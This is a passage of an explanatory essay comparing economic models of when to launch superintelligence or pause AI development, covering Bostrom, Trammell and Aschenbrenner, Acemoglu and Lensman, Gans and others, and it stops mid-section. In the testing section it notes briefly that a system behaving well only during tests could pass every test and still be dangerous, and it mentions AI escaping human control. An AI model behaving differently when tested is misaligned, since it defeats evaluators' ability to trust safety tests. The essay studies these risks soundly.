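He believes that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. A forum commenter similarly objected that in the surgery analogy, a planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. He added that the actual outcome will probably not come from the most legitimate process.

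This explains why the calculation could be useful, but not why imposing the risk on people who refuse it would be acceptable. Requiring majority consent could also change the date. If everyone voted for the date that gave them the longest expected life, the median person, who is a little over 30, would want to wait about 21 years under the more realistic death rates above. A majority would therefore reject a launch in 9.4 years, even if they all accepted Bostrom's way of valuing life.

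Another objection builds on footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom interprets launch risk more broadly as the expected share of people killed. A reader asked whether it would be right to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. The now-or-never model treats this as equal to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the killing horrifying, and the reader argued that the risk of extinction is worse if one cares even slightly about future generations, because extinction leaves no one to rebuild.

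The same argument applies at lower risks. In the running example, launching at the best date would be equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people to give everyone else a very long life.

Bostrom does not treat 97 percent as an acceptable risk. He answered that killing people in a lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same. A lottery with equal chances for everyone would also still lead to very unequal outcomes.

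The distinction between killing and allowing progress is weaker for a developer who launches a system knowing that it may kill everyone. But waiting also lets people die whom AI might have saved. The objection therefore shows that adding up expected years of life leaves out how people die and whether anyone survives, but not that waiting is always better.

### What people want for their children and for humanity

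People also care about what happens to others. An old person might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person might want an earlier one for a parent's. Bostrom thinks these effects roughly cancel out. A planner who gives priority to the old may favour a slightly longer delay, because the people the old care about are usually younger.

Wishes for humanity's survival do not cancel out in this way. A parent may want grandchildren, and many people without children want humanity to continue. Most such wishes are reasons to wait for a safer launch, as long as other dangers are small. When a commenter raised this, Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences and said they belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside.

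A simple person-affecting model leaves out existing people's wish for humanity to survive. Someone who believes that only the interests of people alive today matter can still count that wish.

Defenders of the person-affecting approach point out that governments rarely give distant generations much weight. Bostrom has said that governments spend far more on services for the current population than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave debts for later generations to pay. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

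Critics reply that governments do plan for people not yet born, for instance by requiring nuclear waste to be contained for hundreds of years. Caring less about future people is also different from being indifferent to extinction. One critic suggested imagining that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Most politicians would call that a disaster, but it would not count as a loss in a model that includes only the welfare of people alive today.

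The stronger argument for the person-affecting approach is that existing people have claims of their own. They and their parents may die during a delay, and a total utilitarian calculation can make billions of such deaths almost irrelevant. Those claims justify counting existing people but don't justify excluding everyone else.

### How others may use the result

Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is considering only one moral perspective a "deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He fears that policymakers will treat the paper as a reason to hurry.

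Bostrom defends the person-affecting view only as a possible part of a more complex view, and thinks it is worth studying separately. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper without its qualifications, Bostrom agreed this was plausible and said he was not good at staying "on message".

Bostrom's paper is easy to misread as policy advice. The blog Marginal Revolution introduced it to readers in February 2026 by quoting the abstract, which mentions the person-affecting view but not Bostrom's warning that the analysis does not support any particular policy. The paper's conclusion also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without repeating that this depends on whose interests count. These omissions do not make the model wrong, but its dates apply to a narrower question than when humanity should launch superintelligence.

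### Giving future people some weight

A planner could also count both existing and future people. Let E(t) be the expected remaining years of a person alive today if launch happens after t years, as in Bostrom's basic model. The planner could then maximise

E(t) + 1,400 · k · e^(−ht) · (1 − p(t))

The second term is the value of humanity's long-run future, multiplied by the chance of reaching it. The weight k sets how much that value counts relative to the 1,400 years that a successful launch would give each person alive today. If k is 1, the two count equally. If k is zero, the planner chooses Bostrom's date. As k grows, the best date approaches the one in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, where only humanity's survival counts.

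With a background extinction risk, h, of 0.1 percent a year, the running example gives these results:

| Weight on humanity's future (k) | Best delay (years) | Launch risk (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 18.6 |
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 36.9 | 1.0 |
| Only the future counts | 37.7 | 0.9 |

Raising k from 0 to 1 increases humanity's chance of a good future from about 81 to 90 percent. People alive today lose only about 5 percent of their expected years, because delays of 9 and 16 years are almost equally good for them on average. At a k of 10, they lose about 28 percent.

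Even a k of 10 can mean caring very little about each future person. If humanity lasted a million years at its present size after a successful launch, there would be a million future years of life for each person alive today. In that case, k would be 1 if each future year counted for 0.14 percent as much as a present one, and 10 if it counted for 1.4 percent.

If humanity filled the galaxies Bostrom described in 2003 and lasted a billion years, a weight of one in a billion billion on each possible future person would be enough to bring k to about 9. A planner who multiplies any fixed weight by the number of possible future people can therefore arrive at a date very close to Binder's while claiming to care almost entirely about people alive today.

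A planner who is unsure which moral view is right could instead limit the influence of each view, however many people it counts. Bostrom suggests treating the person-affecting view as one group in a "moral parliament", where influence is divided among different views. Setting k to 1 roughly gives two views equal influence and leads to a delay of about 16 years.

Using the lower, corrected death rate would bring the two views' dates closer together, because it moves the person-affecting date several years later and leaves Binder's date unchanged.

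## When slower progress raises total risk

In the running example, Binder's planner cares only about humanity's survival and waits 38 years to launch AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that someone with the same goal should usually want technology as a whole to develop faster, so that humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage.

In the 2020 version of the paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, one part of the economy makes consumer goods, which create danger, and another makes safety goods, which reduce it. Growiec and Prettner note that the later, joint versions replace safety goods with a single choice of how much consumption to give up for safety. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high".

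### Total risk at two speeds

In the simplest model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out in full in December 2024, humanity moves through a series of technology levels, and each level A has its own yearly hazard of catastrophe, δ(A). All the danger in this model is state risk. The total hazard is the yearly hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

**X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA**

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Faster progress does not change the hazard at each level, but it shortens the time spent there.

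Suppose technology passes through five dangerous stages and is then almost perfectly safe.

| Stage | Yearly hazard (percent) | Hazard over the stage at 20 years each (percentage points) | At 10 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 26 | 13 |

The overall chance of a catastrophe is about 23 percent at the slower speed and 12 percent at the faster one. But faster progress is riskier at first because it reaches the most dangerous stage sooner. After 30 years, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 8.6 percent in the faster world and 4.9 percent in the slower one. The slower world's cumulative risk catches up after 50 years and keeps growing for another 50.

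If the hazard never falls below 0.1 percent a year, the total grows without limit at either speed, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. In this model, faster progress therefore either lowers the chance of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged.

Stopping progress altogether is the worst option for long-run survival. A society that stayed at stage 1 forever would accumulate as much hazard in 130 years as the faster society does on its whole path, and would never reach safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

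A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the coming peak is very high. If the hazard at stage 3 were 5 percent a year instead of 0.5 percent, even the faster path would carry a 44 percent chance of catastrophe. Staying at stage 1 would take 580 years to reach the same cumulative risk. A planner who cares only about surviving forever should still go ahead, but one who cares mainly about the next few centuries should not. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

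Speed can also matter when catastrophe is eventually certain. If technology led to a permanent hazard of 0.5 percent a year, humanity could expect to last another 200 years from that point, compared with 1,000 years if the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent.

### Richer societies pay more for safety

So far there is no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who can give up consumption for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky methods of production. If the planner keeps a share x of the consumption that technology makes possible, then

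C = A · x and δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard unless the planner lowers x. The model assumes that β is larger than α, which means that a society can always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all its new output on safety.

Once it is worth spending anything on safety, the best policy satisfies

**C^(1 − γ) = β · δ · v**

The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra hazard the increase would cause. Here v is the value of humanity's future, and γ is relative risk aversion over consumption, as in Jones's models.

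When γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer but the value of the future does not, so the hazard has to fall to keep the two sides equal. The hazard eventually halves with each doubling of consumption if γ is 2, or with each quadrupling if γ is 1.5.

Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the cumulative hazard finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero. These results hold at any discount rate, so even a planner who cares little about the distant future eventually buys a lot of safety.

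While people are poor, the planner in this model spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology, but later the hazard falls. This pattern is called a Kuznets curve, and economists have used similar models to explain why pollution might first rise and then fall as countries get richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the curve with a γ of 1.5 and growth and discount rates of 2 percent. They start the simulation in 1949 and choose the other values so that the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today. The hazard then rises for about 25 years to a peak of roughly 0.18 percent before declining. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent.

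The hazard declines very slowly. With the same parameters, it is still about 0.045 percent a year after 325 years. By then the planner is giving up more than 97 percent of potential consumption for safety, although people still consume about 17 times as much as today. About a quarter of all the remaining hazard comes after that date. The 65 percent figure therefore assumes that governments will make enormous sacrifices for safety for centuries.

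If technology jumped ahead by ten years today, humanity would skip ten years of hazard, and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Faster growth can also make policy stricter before anyone gets richer, because a planner who expects a better future has more to protect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this with persuading people to care more about future generations. In their model, doubling the level of technology has a similar effect on safety policy to halving the discount rate.

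Progress that continues but slows too much can also make catastrophe certain. With the simulation's parameters, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. (The published condition has a sign error, but the derivation gives this result.) Growth of 2 percent a year is more than fast enough, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed power of time.

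### When policy does not keep up

The argument about wealth assumes that governments choose the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal, even by the standards of a government that discounts the future at ordinary rates.

Competition could also stop richer societies from becoming safer. When Aschenbrenner's first draft appeared, a commenter in the thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a single planner controls safety policy, so this cannot happen.

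In the original model, from Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, the outcome depends on how risk changes when consumption and safety grow by the same proportion. If the hazard rises steeply as the economy grows and new ideas quickly become harder to find, no allocation of resources can prevent an eventual catastrophe. The joint model excludes this kind of case by assuming that β is larger than α.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critical review of Aschenbrenner's paper written with input from Trammell, finds some strong objections to the paper and advises readers not to change their views much because of it. According to Harris, David Thorstad also finds the Kuznets curve an unconvincing reason to expect a safer future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad criticised an earlier draft and that the current model withstands his objections.

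They also give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. Suppose the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)². If technology stays at a level of 1, the total hazard over all time is 1. If it grows with the square root of time, the total is 2. If it grows in proportion to time or faster, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Technological progress doesn't make safety improve any sooner in this example, so faster progress only brings dangerous technologies before the protection is ready.

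This example shows that the main result depends heavily on speeding up everything together, including safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that it may be better to promote some technologies, such as vaccines, and discourage others, such as tools for engineering pathogens. They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulation, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from making regulation strict sooner.

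### When the danger comes from new steps

An experiment in a virology laboratory might start a pandemic, or a new AI system might be uncontrollable as soon as developers switch it on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model such transition risks by letting the yearly hazard depend on the pace of progress, raised to a power ζ (zeta).

If ζ is 1, doubling the pace of progress doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time it lasts, so total risk stays the same. Ten experiments that each carry a 1 percent risk give a total risk of about 9.6 percent, whether scientists finish them in ten years or a hundred. The total would fall if they cancelled the last five experiments but not if they postponed them. Jones's models implicitly assume that ζ is 1.

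Faster progress is safer if ζ is less than 1, and slower progress is safer if ζ is more than 1. In the second case, the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of progress, perhaps because people have less time to notice problems with one new technology before the next arrives.

Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Suppose state risk is 0.1 percent a year and ζ is 2, so that moving through a stage twice as fast doubles the total danger from its new steps. If those steps add 4 percentage points of hazard when the stage takes ten years, the totals are:

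| Years spent on the stage | State risk (percentage points) | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 |

The safest pace is one stage every 20 years. If state risk were a quarter as high, it would be one stage every 40 years. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary, quotes the passage of the December 2025 version that states the general result. When the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace, the risk-minimising growth rate can be finite. It is positive as long as there is any state risk, but it may be much lower than the current rate. In the table, a society that takes ten years over each stage would minimise its risk by halving its speed.

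Safety policy strengthens the case for faster progress, because the planner spends more on safety when progress speeds up and becomes more dangerous, which offsets some of the extra risk. With this response, a brief acceleration in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which equals 5 with the values from their simulation.

But the higher threshold applies only once the planner has started spending on safety, which in the simulation is about 25 years away. Until then the threshold is 1, so in the model, slowing down today is better if danger rises even slightly more than proportionally with the pace of progress. The threshold of 5 also depends on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. This is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to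 buy for itself.

### A pause that produces safety research

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, delay alone produces no safety knowledge, so a society that reaches a given level of technology ten years late faces the same hazard at that level as it would have on time, unless the planner changes policy. In Binder's and Bostrom's models, by contrast, launch risk falls during the wait because researchers are working to reduce it.

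A pause in AI development can be closer to the second case. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which the danger from new steps stops, while the danger from existing systems continues but shrinks as safety knowledge grows. The paper assumes that one year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent.

Safety research can make a long pause worthwhile in the five-stage example. If each stage lasts ten years, stages 2 to 5 carry a total of 12 percentage points of hazard. Suppose humanity pauses at the end of stage 1, where the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and each year of research during the pause cuts the hazard of all later stages by 10 percent. The first year of the pause adds 0.1 points of hazard and removes 1.2. A pause of about 24 years minimizes the chance of catastrophe, lowering it from 12 to about 4 percent.

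A pause is worthwhile here if research reduces later hazards by more than about 0.8 percent a year. If research reduces them by 64 percent a year, the best pause is a little under five years.

Waiting is dangerous in itself, and this part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result still holds. In this example, a pause without safety research still increases total risk. A permanent pause still makes catastrophe certain if there is some existing danger that the research can't reduce, and AI safety research probably can't reduce the danger of nuclear war.

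If other technologies, such as biotechnology, kept advancing and raised the hazard during the pause from 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year, the best pause in the example would shorten from 24 years to about 9.

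## Waiting to learn how dangerous the technology is

In the models so far, waiting lowers launch risk because researchers make AI safer. Waiting can also help if researchers learn how dangerous AI is without making it safer. A launch risk of 50 percent might mean that the outcome of any launch is random, or that a design is either safe or deadly and nobody yet knows which. In the second case, a perfect test would remove all the risk, because developers could launch a safe design and abandon a deadly one.

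### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a new technology brings benefits worth 10 units per period for two periods, but has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, it also does 40 units of damage per period, for a net loss of 30 per period. Society cannot give up the technology after adopting it.

Adopting now brings an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units per period, or 4 over two periods, which is better than never adopting. But suppose one period of study would show whether the technology is harmful. Society would gain nothing during that period and would then adopt the technology only if it was safe, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 = 8 units, twice the gain from adopting now.

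If society waited and learned nothing, it would gain only 2 units. The other 6 are the *option value* of waiting, the benefit of being able to act on later news. They equal the 20 percent chance of discovering harm multiplied by the 30 units of loss society would avoid.

This reason for waiting depends on adoption being irreversible. If society could drop a harmful technology after one period, it should adopt now and keep studying it. It would expect to gain 2 units in the first period and 8 in the second.

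### Gradual adoption across many sectors

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology at different times. The new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses. Acemoglu and Lensman call the discovery of such uses a "disaster", although the economy survives it.

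A disaster will happen at some point with probability μ. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each sector using the new technology at that moment has a probability η of being unable to switch back. A trapped sector then suffers annual damage equal to D times the new technology's output. Damage grows with productivity because more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it. Better language models, for example, can write better disinformation.

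Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year, so μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster.

When the two technologies are equally well suited to every sector, a sector should switch once

**QN − QO > μ · λ · η · [QO / (ρ − gO) + (D − 1) · QN / (ρ − gN)]**

QN and QO are a sector's output with the new and old technologies, gN and gO are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching this year. On the right, μ · λ · η is the yearly chance that a disaster traps the sector. The bracket is the loss if that happens, which is all the output the old technology would have produced plus all future damage beyond the new technology's output.

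Adoption is gradual because D varies between sectors. As μ falls and the new technology's productivity advantage grows, the least dangerous sectors switch first. Adoption speeds up later because the damage a planner will tolerate is roughly proportional to 1/μ, so a fall in μ from 4 to 2 percent raises the tolerable damage much more than a fall from 20 to 18 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman let D range from 1 to 5 and set η at one half, the discount rate at 4 percent and the old technology's growth at 2 percent. Their 20 percent starting value for μ is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. The switching rule then gives these results:

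| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming (percent) | Sectors using the new technology if it grows 2.6 percent a year (percent) | Same, 3.8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 0 | less than 1 |
| 20 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 | 5 | 29 | 14 |
| 40 | 3 | 78 | 30 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 58 |
| 60 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

The first sectors adopt the faster-growing technology in about year 9, and the slower-growing one in about year 18, because its advantage takes longer to build up. But full adoption takes about 59 years for the faster technology and 43 for the slower one.

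The main reason to wait is that damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of all damage is about 71 times the first year's damage if damage grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent. The benefits of a safe technology grow in the same way, but a short delay loses only a small part of them, whereas a trapped sector suffers the damage forever.

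This result depends heavily on the discount rate being close to the growth rate. With a discount rate of 5 percent instead of 4, full adoption would take a little under 32 years for the faster technology and almost 36 for the slower one, so faster growth would mean faster adoption. The model also does not work for growth above the discount rate, so it can't be applied to the 10 percent growth that Jones considers. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth always favours faster adoption if the damage in a sector is smaller than the new technology's output there.

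Firms that bear only part of the damage switch too early. In one of the paper's illustrations, harm worth five times a sector's output costs the firm only about 2.2 times that output. Full adoption then takes about 31 years instead of 43 for the slower technology, and 40 instead of 59 for the faster one. The paper's suggested remedies are a tax on using the technology, or a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-damage sectors choose freely and keeps the others out until a set date.

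### When people discover harm only through use

In this model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) distinguishes "lab learning", in which people learn about a technology's harms without using it, from learning by doing. In his two-period model, people can discover harm only by using AI, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of possible uses in which they adopt AI. If nobody uses AI, nobody learns about its harms, so waiting has no option value.

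The earlier example shows how much this matters. The technology still has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and the figures are expected gains over both periods.

| How society learns | Can it go back? | Adopt everywhere now | Wait one period | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By studying | No | 4 | 8 | Wait |
| By studying | Yes | 10 | 8 | Adopt everywhere now |
| By using it | No | 4 | 2 | Adopt in 67 percent of uses now |
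| By using it | Yes | 10 | 2 | Adopt everywhere now |

In the third row, adopting the new technology in two-thirds of uses gives an expected gain of about 4.7 units. This much adoption has a good chance of revealing any harm, in which case society can keep the remaining third of uses on the old technology.

Even a pessimist may want to adopt early. If the chance of harm were 27 percent, adopting everywhere would do more harm than good on average. But if harm shows up only in use, society should still adopt AI in about 45 percent of uses, even with no way back. If adoption were reversible, it would be worth adopting everywhere at any chance of harm below 40 percent, compared with 25 percent if society could learn nothing. (Two formulas in the January 2024 draft contain slips, so these figures come from maximising the expected gain directly.)

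Gans is concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, some of which depend on how millions of people respond. For instance, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and change people's behaviour only after wide release. His opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) therefore recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms early enough to limit the damage.

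### Learning about an extinction-level harm

The choice between waiting and adopting early therefore depends on whether society can detect a danger without using the technology, and whether it can stop once it has detected one. Learning by doing is a poor guide to extinction-level harms, because people must survive to respond to what they learn. In the example, being able to go back is worth 6 units because society escapes the second period's damage, but it would be worth nothing if the technology killed everyone in the first period.

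Small experiments may not limit the danger, because a single system that escaped human control might be enough to cause extinction. In Gans's model, by contrast, damage is proportional to the number of uses, so a trial in 1 percent of uses does 1 percent of the damage.

Lab learning fits advanced AI better, but only if the lab can detect the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without harm make the technology look safer even when nobody uses it. That makes sense for misuses that people can spot early, but a superintelligence that hasn't been built has had no chance to cause harm, so its harmless record is no evidence that it would be safe. Waiting helps only if researchers use the time to study the danger.

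People may also learn about stronger systems by using weaker ones. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers without causing significant harm. That experience suggests that learning by doing worked for the systems of those years, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which could fail in ways that less capable systems cannot.

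### A speed limit for a regulator who is unsure

A regulator may not know which kind of learning matters more, or how much an AI firm has already learned in private. Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, look for a rule that works as well as possible in the worst case.

In this model, a firm can raise the level of a technology that is either good or bad, but can never lower it. Both the firm and the regulator may learn about the technology as its level rises and as time passes, and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because it captures a large share of the gains or suffers little of the harm.

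The best rule is an *adaptive speed limit*, a maximum level for the technology that the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. The firm pays no tax below the limit and may not exceed it. In the third row of the table above, such a rule might allow AI in 67 percent of uses in the first period and, unless harm had appeared, in all uses in the second.

The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would develop the technology itself, using only its own information. No rule can guarantee society more than developing at that pace would achieve, because in the worst case the firm knows nothing extra. The rest of the proof shows that the speed limit never does worse than that. A firm might go more slowly than the limit because it has private bad news or wants to wait for more information. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, society also gains whenever the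 firm chooses to be careful.

A regulator might also want to change the rule later, and a firm that expected this could act to influence the new rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon. In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), where the firm learned only through research and development, a fixed tax up to a hard quota was enough to give the best guarantee.

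The result would still hold if waiting also gave researchers time to make a bad technology safe. But it does not determine how strict the limit should be, and a regulator with poor information could set it far too high or too low. The result also depends on the firm being less cautious than society. A firm that feared lawsuits more than society feared the harm might hold back a useful technology, and a speed limit could not make it go faster. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out competition. Gan studies a different unknown, the productivity of safety research.

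### Testing a system before launch

Bostrom models a planner who learns in the lab how likely a single launch of a system is to cause a catastrophe. The risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the planner starts by treating all seven values as equally likely. The average is 50 percent, as in the running example.

Safety work lowers the risk at an ordinary pace before the system exists, much faster for a little over a year once researchers have it, and then at the ordinary pace again for several years. Researchers run a test each time the risk has fallen by another 20 percent of its value. The chance of failing the test equals the system's risk at that moment.

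By the first test, the seven possible risks have fallen by a fifth, and their average is 40 percent. The system therefore has a 60 percent chance of passing. To update a probability after a pass, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence) multiplies it by that risk level's own chance of passing and divides by 60 percent. For a system that began with an 80 percent risk, this gives

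14.3 percent × 0.36 / 0.60 = 8.6 percent

After a fail, the calculation uses the chances of failing, so the same system's probability becomes 14.3 × 0.64 / 0.40, or 22.9 percent.

| Initial risk (percent) | Risk at the first test (percent) | Probability after a pass (percent) | Probability after a fail (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 23.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 22.9 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 5.7 |
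| 50 | 40.0 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 80 | 64.0 | 8.6 | 22.9 |
| 95 | 76.0 | 5.7 | 27.1 |
| 99 | 79.2 | 5.0 | 28.3 |

The planner's estimate of launch risk falls from 40 to 24 percent if the system passes one test, and to about 13 percent if it passes a second. If the system fails the first test, the estimate rises to 64 percent. Bostrom notes that these tests can identify terrible systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

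At short intervals, the planner compares launching now with waiting, allowing for what later tests might show, rather than fixing a launch date in advance. Bostrom solves this problem backwards from a final date. He assumes a 3 percent discount rate, life that is twice as good after launch, and his middle value of risk aversion over years of life. The solution is a rule that gives the decision to launch or wait for every date and every set of beliefs.

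He compares this rule with the best fixed pause for a planner who has the same initial beliefs but no tests:

| Years until the system exists | Yearly fall in risk at the ordinary pace (percent) | Average delay without tests (years) | Average delay with tests (years) | Risk at launch without tests (percent) | Risk at launch with tests (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 22.9 | 20.6 |
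| 0 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 15.4 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 20.2 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 15.1 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

*Delays count from the moment the system exists.*

The paper describes the seven risk levels as applying when the system first exists. But the figures in the last six rows make sense only if the risk levels apply today and safety work lowers them before the system arrives.

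Tests lengthen the average delay in four cases and shorten it in the other four. In the second row, tests raise the average risk at launch by 1.5 percentage points, but the planner is better off because it no longer has to hold back safe systems for more than six years. The averages also combine very different delays. In the first row, the planner waits about 1.4 years on average if the system's initial risk is 1 percent, and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent.

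The overall benefit is small, raising expected utility by 0.06 to 3.6 percent. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Researchers could also learn from real tests what to fix, a benefit the model leaves out.

But the model may also be too optimistic, because it treats each test as an independent chance to catch a dangerous system. If the second test missed the same dangers as the first, passing it would add no information. The estimated risk after two passes would then be 19 percent instead of 13 percent, and all of the improvement since the first test would come from safety work. A system that behaved well only during tests could pass every one and still be dangerous.

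Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, and the same is true of any wait for information. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 8 units because society will reject the technology if the study finds it harmful. If competition or political pressure led society to adopt the technology whatever the study found, waiting would be worth only 2 units, compared with 4 for adopting now.

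## Pausing during a rapid rise in AI capability

In Gan's model of an 18-month climb in AI capability, the effect of a pause depends heavily on when it begins. With Gan's numbers, a year-long pause near the start of the climb removes most of the risk, while a pause in the last two months adds to it.

Gan's paper is an unrefereed working paper from November 2026. Its main numbers, including the length of the rapid rise in capability and the 75 percent risk of losing control of AI if development proceeds at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American AI companies. Gan stresses that these numbers are judgments, not estimates, so the results below show what follows if the judgments are right.

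### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

A lab in the model has one main resource, *compute*, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. The lab divides it among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The total stock of compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does.

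Capability, F, is 0 when AI can fully automate software engineering and 1 when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Better models speed up the research that produces their successors, so capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, covering the upper half of its range in the last three months.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. With 5 percent of compute, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of the hazard at every later stage. The monthly hazard is

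**[h(F) + k(F) · F′] · e^(−S)**

Here h(F) is the state risk of running a system of capability F, k(F) is the transition risk of each step up in capability, and F′ is the pace of progress. Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion. During a pause, F′ is zero, so only the state risk remains.

Gan assumes that the two kinds of danger contribute equally at full speed, and that three-quarters of the total comes in the upper half of the capability range. Under these assumptions, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A month at that final rate would carry a 70 percent risk of catastrophe.

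### What one more month of pause is worth

Suppose the lab pauses for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done, only a month later. The pause adds an amount m of safety knowledge (m has nothing to do with mortality here), which reduces all later hazard by roughly a fraction m. If A is the total hazard still ahead, the month saves about m · A. Meanwhile the existing system remains dangerous, at a rate of w = h(F) · e^(−S) a month. The net value of the month is therefore

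**m · A − w**

At the start of the climb, A is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75 percent risk. Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, and standing still adds only 0.002 of hazard. A month of pause is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Gan's formulas give these values at later dates:

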